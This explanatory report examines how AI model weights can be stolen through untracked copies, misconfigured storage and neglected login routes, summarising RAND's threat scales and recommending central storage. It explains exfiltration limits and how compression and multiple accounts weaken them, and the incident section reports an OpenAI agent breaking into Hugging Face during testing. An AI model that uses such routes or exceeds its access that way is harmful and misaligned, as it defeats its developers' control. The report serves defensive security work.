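# Untracked copies and misconfigured storage as routes to AI model weights

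## Model weights, their copies and three routes around the main defences

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model has billions of them, and training adjusts them a little at a time until the model predicts its training text well. The finished model does everything by running its input through these numbers. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their strongest models but keep the weights private. A customer's text goes to the company's servers, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back.

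A private set of weights is still a computer file, and people copy files. An attacker can steal weights by breaking through a company's defences with a stolen password or a software flaw, or by going around those defences. There may be a second copy on a server that nobody watches, a storage setting that lets strangers in, or an old login method that the security team forgot to disable. In 2024, the research organisation RAND put these routes into their own category, "Bypassing Primary Security System Altogether".

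### What a thief gets

GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, according to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). These prices are dated, but the gap between them explains why the weights are worth stealing. A thief avoids the cost of training and needs only hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the layout of the network into which the weights fit. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and adds that an attacker might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights anyway.

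Most of a developer's controls stop working once the we weights are on somebody else's machine. Account checks, usage logs and filters on dangerous requests all run on the developer's servers, which the thief no longer uses. The model's trained habit of refusing such requests is stored in the weights, but a thief can undo it. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, explains that this can be done by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples of the behaviour the developer tried to remove. A later RAND report on stolen research know-how, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), notes that a weight file gives its holder a capability that works at once, whereas a secret training method is useful only to a group with the chips, data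 and engineers to apply it.

Nevo told Rodriguez that how quickly a stolen model loses its value depends on what the thief wants. In a race between countries or companies, the advantage fades as newer models appear, though it might still amount to years. But if someone wants to do a particular terrible thing and the stolen model is capable of it, the model is just as useful to them after the original company builds a better one. This matters a good deal for stray copies, many of which will be of old models.

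Frontier weights are also large. The size of the file is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one, so a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. RAND put the frontier models of 2024 in the terabytes and expected them to grow. It counted their size as a help to defenders because such a large transfer is easier to notice or block, though someone has to be monitoring the machine the file leaves from. Engineers also often round weights to fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run, which shrinks the file. At half a byte each, the same trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes.

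None of this applies to models whose developers publish the weights, because guarding a copy is pointless when anyone can download one.

### The copies one model leaves behind

RAND considered five environments in which a company has to protect a model: training, research on the trained model, use inside the company, public service through an API (the interface through which customers' software sends requests), and installation at another organisation that runs the model itself. Copies accumulate as a model moves through these environments. RAND names some of these copies, including backups, research teams' local copies and files left over from training. The others follow from how such systems are normally built.

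Training produces the first copies. A run lasts weeks or months on thousands of chips, some of which will fail, so the training software automatically saves regular checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights from which engineers can restart. When the run ends, the team needs the last checkpoint and perhaps a few others for comparison, and the rest stay on disk until someone remembers to delete them. A late checkpoint can be nearly as capable as the finished model. If it was saved before the developer trained the model to refuse harmful requests, a thief has no guardrails to remove.

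Next, researchers test the model, study its internals and train variants of it, and they may copy the weights to a separate server that has the tools they like. RAND specifically mentions the copy that a researcher meant to be temporary. Such a copy can survive if the experiment runs late, the researcher moves to another project or company, and whoever inherits the server doesn't know what is in the folder. Some fine-tuned versions are small add-on files that are useless without the original, but others are complete sets of weights, as large as the original and about as capable. These have a new name, so a search for the original's file name will miss them.

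Backups are a different problem because they are supposed to exist. Infrastructure staff schedule software to copy whole disks, including any model weights on them, and these copies remain after the original weights are deleted. The staff may not know that the backups contain a frontier model, and those responsible for the model may not think of the backups.

Once the model goes into service, customers expect it to be available at any hour, so engineers load the weights onto many machines, often in several data centres. These production replicas are probably the copies a company knows best while they are in use. They become easier to lose track of when a newer model takes over and the old one's machines and storage pass to other uses. Staff may also run the model internally, on systems separate from the public service, which creates further copies.

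Other organisations hold some copies. Even at the lowest of its security levels, RAND assumes that a company keeps its weights mainly with standard cloud providers, whose guarded data centres help protect them. But the developer's own staff still have to set the permissions on that storage, and a team can open a new storage account in minutes and soon forget about it. A customer who runs the model on its own premises has its own administrators and backup schedule, and the developer may have little more than a contract as assurance of what happens to the file.

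RAND accounts for this sprawl in its description of a company at the second security level. It says the internal network may hold "multiple untracked copies" of the weights, for example because researchers moved them to another server, and that the company's protections should cover those copies too. No AI laboratory appears to have published an inventory of its own copies, so the typical number is not publicly known.

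### The RAND report and its two scales

*Securing AI Model Weights* has six authors. Nevo, Ajay Karpur, Yogev Bar-On, Henry Alexander Bradley and Jeff Alstott worked at RAND, and Dan Lahav came from the security company Pattern Labs. An interim version appeared in 2023. RAND announced the final report in its newsletter of 30 May 2024, *One Way to Make AI More Secure*, and a lightly corrected edition followed in June. Nevo's short brief, *A Playbook for Securing AI Model Weights*, summarises the reasons for protecting weights, the avenues of attack, the security levels and the recommended measures. The full report has the detailed definitions, the examples and the account of the method.

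That method relies mainly on interviews with experts, 32 according to the methods chapter and 31 according to the conclusion. The 32 were fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies (eight of them in information security), six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats. The authors also read academic papers, government documents, security reports and press coverage. They warn that not every expert supports every conclusion.

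From all this they compiled 38 attack vectors, each a distinct way for an attacker to get closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories that range from malicious code and stolen credentials to bribery and armed break-ins. They included a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully against real systems. Without such evidence, they included it only if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts testified to cases that are not public. Most of the real-world evidence comes from thefts of data other than model weights.

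RAND describes attackers using a scale of operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. Each level is an upper bound on the people, time and money behind a single operation, and includes all the capabilities of the levels below it.

| Level | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
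| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; an insider has far less | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups on standard operations | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover |
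| OC5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Defences have a matching scale, SL1 to SL5. A system is at SL1 if it can likely stop OC1 attackers, at SL2 if it can likely stop most OC2 efforts, and so on. The wording weakens at higher levels, and an SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet build one. For each level, the report lists a benchmark, which is the set of security measures RAND estimates are the minimum. The benchmarks are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2. RAND offers them as a starting point for security teams and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

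The scale first includes insiders at OC3, so the SL2 benchmark does not cover them. This is a problem for stray copies because people who work at an organisation are the best placed to find its forgotten checkpoints.

### Three ways around

RAND lists three vectors in this category and says they all involve an alternative path to the weights that is "not top of mind to the security team".

*Incorrect configuration or security policy implementation* covers two kinds of failure. In the first, a wrong setting grants access that nobody intended, as when a database of sensitive information is open to the internet. In the second, the company has a sound policy but never puts it into effect. An audit of the policy documents would miss this second failure, and only a check of the systems themselves would catch it.

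*Additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data* are copies that a company monitors or protects less thoroughly than what RAND calls the "main copy". Some are kept on purpose, like a backup or a research team's working copy, but the security team doesn't know about them or hasn't spent the effort to secure them. Others survive by accident, and nobody knows they exist. A company can ask its staff to declare the copies they use, but it has to search for the forgotten ones. People sometimes call these copies "shadow copies". RAND does not use the term, and it is best avoided because in Windows it already means the disk snapshots that the Volume Shadow Copy Service takes for backup software.

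*Alternative (less secure) authentication or access schemes* are ways into a system other than its standard login. RAND's examples are the procedure for a user who has lost a password or security key, the emergency route for urgent access without the usual authorisation, and the means by which an administrator gets into another user's account. Older login interfaces that predate multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of the password) are also in this category. These routes tend to be weak because fewer people use and check them.

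Two neighbouring categories in RAND's list are easy to confuse with this one. Suppose a laboratory keeps its main weights in a store that opens only to engineers with a hardware key. An attacker who tricks an engineer into approving a login, then uses that engineer's access, is compromising existing credentials. An attacker who finds a flaw in the software that verifies the keys is undermining the access control system itself. An attacker who finds last year's checkpoint on a research server that does not require a key has done neither, and even good defences on the main store would not have stopped them. RAND likewise concludes that if less secure copies exist, a thief can still get the weights from a company whose security is otherwise comprehensive.

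The categories overlap. RAND puts a misconfigured server that exposed passwords under credentials, because the attacker went on to use the passwords, and it discusses emergency access in both categories. It says it made the categories mainly for readability. Honest mistakes by staff fall under headings like misconfiguration, while the human intelligence category covers people whom an adversary has bribed, threatened or planted.

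Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later adapted the taxonomy, with small changes, to research know-how. They call the category "Bypassing the access control system altogether" and list only misconfiguration and additional copies under it, leaving out alternative login schemes. They also extend the idea of a stray copy to chat logs, abandoned code repositories and drafts of conference talks, any of which can reveal a method but is unlikely to expose a terabyte of weights.

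## Expert judgement: how likely these routes are to work and why RAND recommends central storage

The experts RAND interviewed also judged how likely each of these routes is to work. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) summarises their judgements as feasibility scores from 1 to 5, one for each attack vector at each level of attacker.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
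|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfiguration, or a policy never put into effect | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Additional, less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Alternative, less secure ways of logging in | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, 3 means 40 to 60 percent, 4 means 60 to 80 percent, and 5 means more than 80 percent. By these scores, an amateur with $1,000 and a few days has at least a 20 percent chance of succeeding through an untracked copy, and a leading state-backed group has a chance of more than 80 percent.

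An attack counts as "getting somewhere" if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if several more steps remain. The score describes a single operation by the most capable kind of actor in the category against an average technology company with only the security that is available everywhere, roughly SL1. So the 5 does not mean that a state has an 80 percent chance of stealing a well-defended laboratory's model. RAND adds that the chance of at least one success rises when many attackers try. That is true across many companies, but repeated attempts on one company are not independent, because they all fail if it has no stray copy to find.

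Nevo and colleagues first asked the experts for estimates, then showed them tentative scores and invited corrections, and finally held workshops where the experts could argue face to face. Most experts commented on only a minority of the 38 vectors, and the researchers encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The final scores reflect what the researchers call a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, which is looser than an average. The researchers disregarded claims that known attacks contradicted.

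Experts disagreed relatively little about this category, as with the other purely digital ones. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, because those with no strong view on stray copies may have moved on to more contentious topics, and the report doesn't include the number of people who commented on each vector. The experts also agreed less about OC4 and OC5, the two levels where untracked copies are rated 5, than about OC1 to OC3.

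For a weak attacker, tricking staff is easier than finding a stray copy. It scores 3 at OC1 and 4 at OC2, while copies score 2 at both levels. At OC4, however, copies are one of only nine vectors, out of 38, that get the top score of 5. The other eight are standard state hacking methods, such as exploiting unpatched software and compromising suppliers.

### Why copies reach 5 and wrong settings stop at 3

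RAND does not explain why the rows differ, but its definition of the score suggests a reason. The score combines the chances that the weakness exists at the target, that the attacker can exploit it, and that the attacker is willing to. Money and people help an attacker find and exploit a weakness, but they do much less to create one, because the mistake is the defender's.

Finding open databases on the internet takes little effort because software does much of the searching, so even attackers with modest resources find a good share of them. Suppose that half of typical technology companies (an invented figure) have a wrong setting that leads towards their most valuable files. Even an attacker with unlimited resources would then succeed only half the time, so the score would stay at 3 however capable the attacker became.

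Nearly every developer, by contrast, has extra copies of its weights. Attackers struggle to find and reach them because they are often on an internal server or in a backup system that outsiders cannot see. A state-backed group has far more time and people for this than an amateur, and under the scoring rules it can use other attacks to get into the internal network and look around. The scores for alternative logins climb more steadily, from 1 to 4, and here Nevo and colleagues do hint at why. They say that looking for a neglected login takes systematic, meticulous work, but that using it should be fairly easy if the company has made the relevant mistake.

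The 40 to 60 percent estimate for OC3 does not fit this account. OC3 includes insiders, and a research engineer who knows which server holds last year's checkpoints ought to have a better chance than that. Perhaps the experts had outside criminals in mind, or doubted that an insider would take the risk.

### What RAND asks for at each security level

RAND's rule is that a defence against a particular vector belongs in the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1. Amateurs score 2 for both misconfiguration and stray copies, so defences against these should begin at SL1, but most of them don't. An SL1 company restricts access to the relevant groups of staff and trusts employees to keep sensitive files on company systems. The only item under configuration management is that idle screens lock. Nevo and colleagues say they settled the levels through repeated consultation with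 experts, not by a strict formula, so this isn't exactly an error. But a company that stops at SL1 is the kind of target against which the experts gave amateurs a 20 to 40 percent chance of success.

Measures aimed at copies start at SL2. The company may keep the weights only on servers, never on laptops, and nobody may copy them into "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system". The company must either have a mechanism that prevents unauthorised copies or search its network for them regularly. Protections for every copy include encryption, logged access and a hardware key at login. Prevention looks like the better option because a search can miss a renamed or compressed file, and a copy made the day after a search survives at least until the next one.

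At SL2, the security team monitors critical settings for misconfiguration, and the staff who manage storage learn which errors would expose the weights. At SL3, the company also frequently compares its systems with a "gold image", a protected reference copy of the correct software and configuration. A mismatch might indicate an intruder, but RAND also wants the company to correct innocent mistakes before they accumulate.

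At SL3 the company also controls copying. It keeps the weights in a small number of centrally managed locations, on machines that it doesn't share with less secure uses. Training, research and production may each have a separate copy. Several people must approve any new full copy, for example one needed to set up a data centre, and they must include a key executive such as the chief information security officer. They approve a fixed number of copies, all of which stay within the access control system, and the company monitors and records the copying. At most 20 people may have the ability to make copies. If the company also records deletions, it has a copy registry, which is a maintained record of every device and location where weights are stored.

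Nevo and colleagues suggest that at SL3 the security team might put a fake set of weights on a poorly secured server that no employee has access to, so that any attempt to open the files sets off an alarm. Many experts thought such traps were ineffective.

The defences against alternative logins are more scattered. SL1 calls for single sign-on, which reduces the number of separate ways into company systems. At SL3, two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and no emergency override can let one person skip the second approval. SL5 eliminates recovery procedures for the keys that protect the weights, so if somebody loses such a key, the data are permanently lost.

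### Why the copies have to come together first

Nevo and colleagues call centralization "a prerequisite for many other forms of security and control". They write this in their summary of SL2, although the detailed SL2 measures still allow untracked copies and strict central storage arrives only at SL3. Other controls depend on centralization because access lists, logs and encryption keys protect a copy only while it is in the storage system they belong to. A company might cut the number of people who can read its main store from 300 to 30 without making a copy elsewhere any safer, and the main store's log would not show the theft of that copy. Kevin Townsend notes in SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* that a skilled intruder can take the weights without altering the original file, so the company may not discover the theft in any other way either.

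In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo described this as a sequence of steps. A company first brings all copies into a system that controls and monitors access, then reduces the number of people who can read them, then hardens the interfaces those people use. To illustrate the second step, Nevo gave the example of 50 employees who can all read the full weights. Even if the company is 98 percent sure that each of them would not steal the weights, there is an almost two-thirds chance of a leak. A company can't count how many people have access until it knows all the places where the weights can be read.

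Weights are files, so a company can gather them on secured servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that research know-how is much harder to centralize.

### How much a controlled server slows a thief

One of RAND's examples shows what a company gains by keeping weights in a controlled place. Researchers may run any code they like on a server that stores the weights. One connection only takes in code and data. The other sends out results, at no more than 400 KB an hour. Someone who used the whole allowance to smuggle out weights would get

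400 KB × 24 × 365 ≈ 3.5 GB a year,

and a model of 1 TB would take about 285 years.

But a thief may not need the full terabyte. Versions compressed to 4 bits per weight still perform decently, and many frontier models are mixtures of "experts", which are partly separate networks, and a fraction of them might be dangerous on its own. Nevo and colleagues therefore advise companies to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the file. At a tenth of the size, the theft takes about 28 years. By the figures Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris, a thief who keeps 4 of every 16 bits and one expert out of eight needs a thirty-second of the file, which takes about nine years to steal.

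Even that may be too optimistic for the defender. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) points out that ordinary compression has to leave a model quick to run. A thief doesn't need to run the model while moving the file, and can accept slow, compute-heavy decompression afterwards, then fine-tune the model to recover its performance. By relaxing the speed constraint, the researchers produced much smaller files than earlier methods had. RAND allowed for this by preferring a discount even larger than ten. Theft time shrinks in proportion to file size, so a company has to revisit its limit as compression improves.

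A company could also easily loosen the limit by accident. Nevo and colleagues suggest a more flexible arrangement in which approved researchers could each receive a quota of 1 GB of output a month, with a cap of, for example, 50 accounts. An attacker would need more than eight years to take a tenth of a 1 TB model through one account, but only two months through all 50. Over a year, the 50 accounts would allow 600 GB to be removed, far above the ceiling of 1 percent of the weights per year that RAND gives as an example in the same passage. One attacker is unlikely to control every account, but the company needs to limit the total as well as each person's output.

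An untracked copy outside the server has no transfer limit. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, which is ordinary for a server, copying a terabyte takes a little over two hours.

The number of copies matters as well. Here is an illustration with invented figures. Suppose a company has 20 copies, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of exposure in a given year. The chance that at least one is exposed is

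1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33,

or 33 percent. With three copies it would be about 6 percent.

Real copies are not independent, because many share their settings. If an engineer created all 20 storage accounts from one template, a mistake in the template exposes them all. If the copies share every setting, the chance that at least one is exposed drops back to 2 percent, the same as for a single copy. If copies often but not always fail together, the chance is between 2 and 33 percent. This partly supports using uniform settings, which are easier to check in a central store. Stray copies are unlikely to benefit, because nobody keeps their settings consistent, and the risk for each one may be well above 2 percent.

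### What central storage costs

Much of the burden of SL3 falls on researchers. Nevo and colleagues acknowledge that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model) gives users full access to the weights, so it does not meet the SL3 requirements. If a company adopted SL3 now, tools its staff use every day would stop working.

RAND recommends restricting how people use the weights, because it believes most work doesn't require reading them freely. The security team can approve particular functions. For fine-tuning, one function could run inputs through the model and another could return the corrections needed for training, without showing the researcher any weights. Each function needs careful review, because even one that returns a single weight could be run repeatedly to copy the whole model. Researchers who need to write their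 own code can use the server with limited output. For the few who need to read large amounts of the weights, RAND suggests an isolated network in a secured room, where they can do as they please but can't take data out.

Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that balancing security against researchers' needs is "a very painful tradeoff", and accepted that laboratories do in some sense need hundreds of people to work with the weights. Better tools can reduce some of this conflict. For example, a chart uses far more of an output allowance if the server sends it as a picture than if the server sends the numbers and the researcher's own computer draws it. People disagree about whether some interpretability research needs free access to the weights.

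The experts disagreed about how strict the controls should be. Some told Nevo and colleagues that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access is cut sharply, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. They disagreed just as much about output limits, which some considered extremely useful and others thought were ineffective and seriously harmful to legitimate work. They agreed much more on the SL1 and SL2 benchmarks than on the details of SL3. The SL2 rule that a company should prevent or search for stray copies therefore has firmer support than the SL3 limit of 20 people who can make copies.

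Central storage still allows the replicas and backups that services need. SL3 allows several approved locations, and SL4 allows several protected setups, each of which may be one device or an entire data centre. A public service can therefore run on many machines inside one guarded boundary. Expanding it into a new building will be slower, since each new copy needs approval.

Concentrating weights in a few large stores adds less risk of theft than it might seem to, because a thief needs only one copy, and 20 scattered copies give the thief 20 chances to steal the same weights. Large stores are still concentrated targets. The loss is greater if one store holds several generations of models or if an attacker wants to destroy the weights, and the store's administrators become more attractive to bribe. At SL3, RAND asks for two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if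 the other fails completely.

Security measures restrict use most at SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built facilities for running trained models, protected against the most advanced states, and says that companies could build them with proven technology. The facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND accepts that these constraints rule them out for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

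## Recorded incidents: exposed storage, stray copies and leaked models

Attackers have used all three routes against companies and government agencies, mostly to reach personal records and passwords. Very few recorded cases involve model weights. The two best known are leaks that seem to have started from copies the developers had given to outsiders.

### Microsoft's link to 38 terabytes

Microsoft's AI researchers used GitHub to share some open-source image-recognition models. The download link contained an access token for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Such a token can be limited to particular files, but this one gave access to the whole storage account. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the account held another 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' workstations. The backups contained passwords, private keys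 and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages. The token also let anyone with the link overwrite and delete files.

The exposure lasted almost three years, starting in July 2020 according to iTnews' *Token error left Microsoft data exposed*. The token was due to expire in October 2021, but somebody extended it to 2051. According to TechTarget, the cloud security company Wiz reported the problem on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft blocked outside access two days later. Microsoft said its customers had faced no risk.

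Microsoft scanned public code for exposed secrets, and the scanner had found this link, but the finding was dismissed as a false alarm. CS Hub reports that Microsoft has since fixed the fault and widened the scan to flag any token that grants excessive permissions or lasts too long. Vumetric's *Microsoft leaks 38TB of private data via unsecured Azure storage* (2023) quotes a warning from Wiz that these tokens are "very hard to track" because Azure has no central way to manage them. This matters for RAND's remedy because a company could put all its weights in one storage account and still not know how many working links to that account exist.

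RAND lists the case under misconfiguration, but it also involved stray copies. The exposure was serious because the account held workstation backups, and the person who created the link may well not have known they were there. If the account had held only the public models, the misconfigured token would have exposed little that outsiders couldn't already download. Nobody has reported finding unreleased model weights among the files.

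### Backups, laptops and open consoles

Among RAND's examples of less secure copies, the Uber case is the closest parallel to a forgotten checkpoint. Uber kept backups of user databases in a nonproduction environment (a system that does not run the live service), and attackers exploited its weaker security, so better protection for the live database would not have helped. RAND's description fits Uber's 2016 breach, in which intruders took data on 57 million riders and drivers. The intruders had found a key to Uber's cloud storage in the company's code on GitHub, and Uber learned of the theft when they wrote to demand money.

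Other copies were taken off-site on portable devices. A thief stole a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs had personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB device in the street with the airport's confidential security plans on it. Model weights could be lost in the same way, because portable drives that hold a terabyte or more are widely sold.

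RAND's examples of alternative logins include Tesla, one of hundreds of organisations that left the administration consoles of Kubernetes open to the internet without a password. Kubernetes is software that runs programs across many servers, and AI companies commonly use it for training. When the security company RedLock found Tesla's open console in 2018, intruders were already using Tesla's servers to mine cryptocurrency. The console also exposed credentials for a storage account with data from vehicles. According to RAND, such gaps occur because interfaces meant for technical staff get less scrutiny than those meant for the public.

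Old login methods can also remain available after security improves elsewhere. In another of RAND's examples, attackers got into the software company Citrix by trying passwords through IMAP, an older way of connecting to email.

These cases show that the three routes work, and that large companies with professional security teams make the mistakes that open them. They are weaker evidence about model weights, because a database of personal records is valuable to almost any criminal who finds it, whereas a thief with a weight file needs expensive hardware to use it or a buyer who has some.

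### LLaMA and Mistral

According to RAND, at least one and arguably two models that ranked among the best of their day have leaked and cannot be recalled. The two are Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral.

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a noncommercial licence. About a week later, somebody posted the files on a file-sharing network, where anyone could download them. That person has not been publicly identified, but an approved recipient probably passed the files on. The largest version had 65 billion weights, which take up 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, small enough to share easily.

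In January 2024 an unreleased model appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was Mistral's. He blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access. The leaked file was a compressed version of an older model, and it carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a copy. Even so, the press report that RAND cites said it performed nearly as well as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A company therefore cannot assume that an old or compressed copy is harmless.

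Neither the Mistral leak nor the LLaMA leak fits this category well. Mistral's customer had permission to hold the weights, and whoever leaked LLaMA very probably did too, so neither had to find a neglected server or a wrong setting. Both leaks were misuse of authorised access. An inventory would not have prevented them, since both developers knew they had given out copies.

The leaks support RAND's concern about the number and location of copies. Once Meta had sent LLaMA to outside researchers, the model's secrecy depended on the least careful of them, and Meta had no way to monitor their machines.

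### AI companies in 2025 and 2026

More recent incidents at AI companies involved several of the errors RAND describes. In January 2025, security researchers found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had left a database open to the internet without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. The researchers did not report finding any model weights in it.

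In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers, during a model test. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that on its way the agent used a service that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open without a login. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with public models. The disclosure does not list weights among the material reached, though the company was still assessing the damage when it published.

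The case closest to a theft of weights is the breach of Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026, the company discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the intruder had reached settings used in customers' evaluation jobs, which included keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. Fireworks said at first that it had no evidence of access to customers' models.

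That changed on 9 November, when Fireworks said, after an investigation with the security firm Palo Alto Networks, that for a limited set of accounts the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). David describes the last item as incomplete model weights. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, writes that the criminals stole "AI-specific data", which may or may not include the weights. These accounts confirm that intruders reached some weights, but not that they took a working model. An incomplete model may be useless if some of its layers are missing, but might be repairable if it lacks only a small part.

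Fireworks had a second breach on 24 October. Attackers got in through an outside cloud provider that hosted its research machines, then ran their own program there. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, whose report Claims Journal republished, that the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

RAND would probably classify the first breach under compromised credentials and the second under supply chain attacks. Fireworks has not said how the credentials were first compromised, so a configuration error may have been the cause. For Fireworks' customers, it was much like losing a stray copy, because their data sat on or behind systems that another company held the credentials for. The attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence details in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, without triggering Uber's alerts.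 State filings so far cover nearly 7,900 people, according to Stan (2026), in *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI*.

The coding company Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents. Some of those records still contained working credentials, which led to a tampered software extension that Cursor's marketplace served for about 11 hours. The workspace company Notion said the exposed data included chats with its AI. David cautions that the public statements do not confirm that a single intrusion caused all three cases. The three companies reported losing personal data, credentials and chats, not weights.

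### How common the errors are

RAND reports that over 11 percent of more than 20,000 US data breaches made public by government bodies, or at least 2,200 cases, involved an unintentional disclosure by the organisation itself. This is a share of breaches, so it doesn't measure how many companies have a wrong setting at any given time. It is also a poor match for RAND's category, because unintentional disclosure can mean an email sent to the wrong person, which has little to do with weights, while a break-in through a badly configured server may well be recorded as hacking.

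Criminals broke into nearly 23,000 MongoDB databases that one common setting had left without a password, and held them to ransom. One hacker published over half a million easily guessed logins for internet-connected devices. Neither count comes with the total number of systems that could have been exposed, so neither yields a rate.

RAND cites a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub contain an unprotected secret, such as a password or a key. At that rate, a team that made 10,000 commits a year would make 55 that exposed secrets. A well-run AI laboratory presumably does better than the average GitHub user, and many leaked keys give access to nothing important, but one leaked key was enough for the Uber breach.

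None of this measures the share of AI developers that have an exposed store or a forgotten checkpoint, which is what a policymaker would most like to know. Outsiders can count databases reachable from the public internet, but only the developer, or an auditor it lets in, can count the copies on its internal servers.

### No confirmed theft, and what that is worth

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that as of December 2025 there were "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft". This is compatible with RAND's count because the two cover different things. Theft means taking weights without permission to have them, whereas a leak happens by accident or through somebody who already held the weights, as with Mistral. An open storage account becomes a leak or a theft only when an outsider downloads the file, and the owner may never learn whether anyone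 did.

The distinction between a leak and a theft helps in working out which defence failed, but it matters much less for the consequences, since nobody can recall a file from the internet. If anything, a public leak spreads a model further than a theft does, because a thief has reason to keep it private.

The Fireworks breach is the only later case that comes close to changing the safety report's statement, and it would do so only if someone confirmed that the intruders copied the weights. A US government warning of September 2026 concerns distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three agencies said that six AI firms based in China had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. Distillation produces an imitation, and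 the original weights never leave the developer's servers. The campaigns are slight evidence that the six firms did not have the weights, since a firm that had them would have less reason to distill the models. However, a state that had stolen the weights might not share them with its companies.

We would expect an empty public record whether nobody had stolen weights or a few careful thieves had. Copying leaves the original in place, and often no log shows who read a stray copy. RAND says that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

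Disclosure rules also leave gaps in the public record. American states require companies to report the loss of personal data, which is how the number of affected Uber drivers came out, but those laws don't cover a weight file as such. Cases tend to become known when someone wants publicity or money, which a spy does not. Examples include a security company publishing its research, a criminal demanding a ransom, or a person posting a model for everyone to download.

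Some arithmetic helps to show how much the silence proves. If thieves have copied frontier weights *n* times, and each theft independently has a probability *p* of becoming public, the chance that the record is still empty is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 10 percent, which is a guess, the record would still be empty 35 percent of the time after ten thefts, so an empty record is only weak evidence against ten. After a hundred thefts, the chance of an empty record would be less than one in 30,000. But if *p* is only 1 percent, all hundred would stay hidden 37 percent of the time. The public record therefore makes widespread theft by careless criminals unlikely, since their thefts would tend to come out. It is much weaker evidence about the state-backed groups that RAND's experts gave the best chance of finding a stray copy.

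## Evidence of practice: company policies, regulation and outside assessments

Incident records can't show how many AI developers have a forgotten checkpoint or an exposed store, so the rest of the evidence comes from company policies, regulation and outside assessments. RAND's remedy has been widely accepted on paper. Most of the large Western developers have signed a European code under which they should keep a register of every copy of their weights, but no public audit appears to confirm that any of them has a complete register.

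### Europe's registry of copies

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give them adequate cybersecurity, but it doesn't list the measures. Independent experts listed measures in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, contains the rule closest to RAND's remedy. A company that signs must keep "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored". The parameters are the weights, and the stated aim is accountability for every copy.

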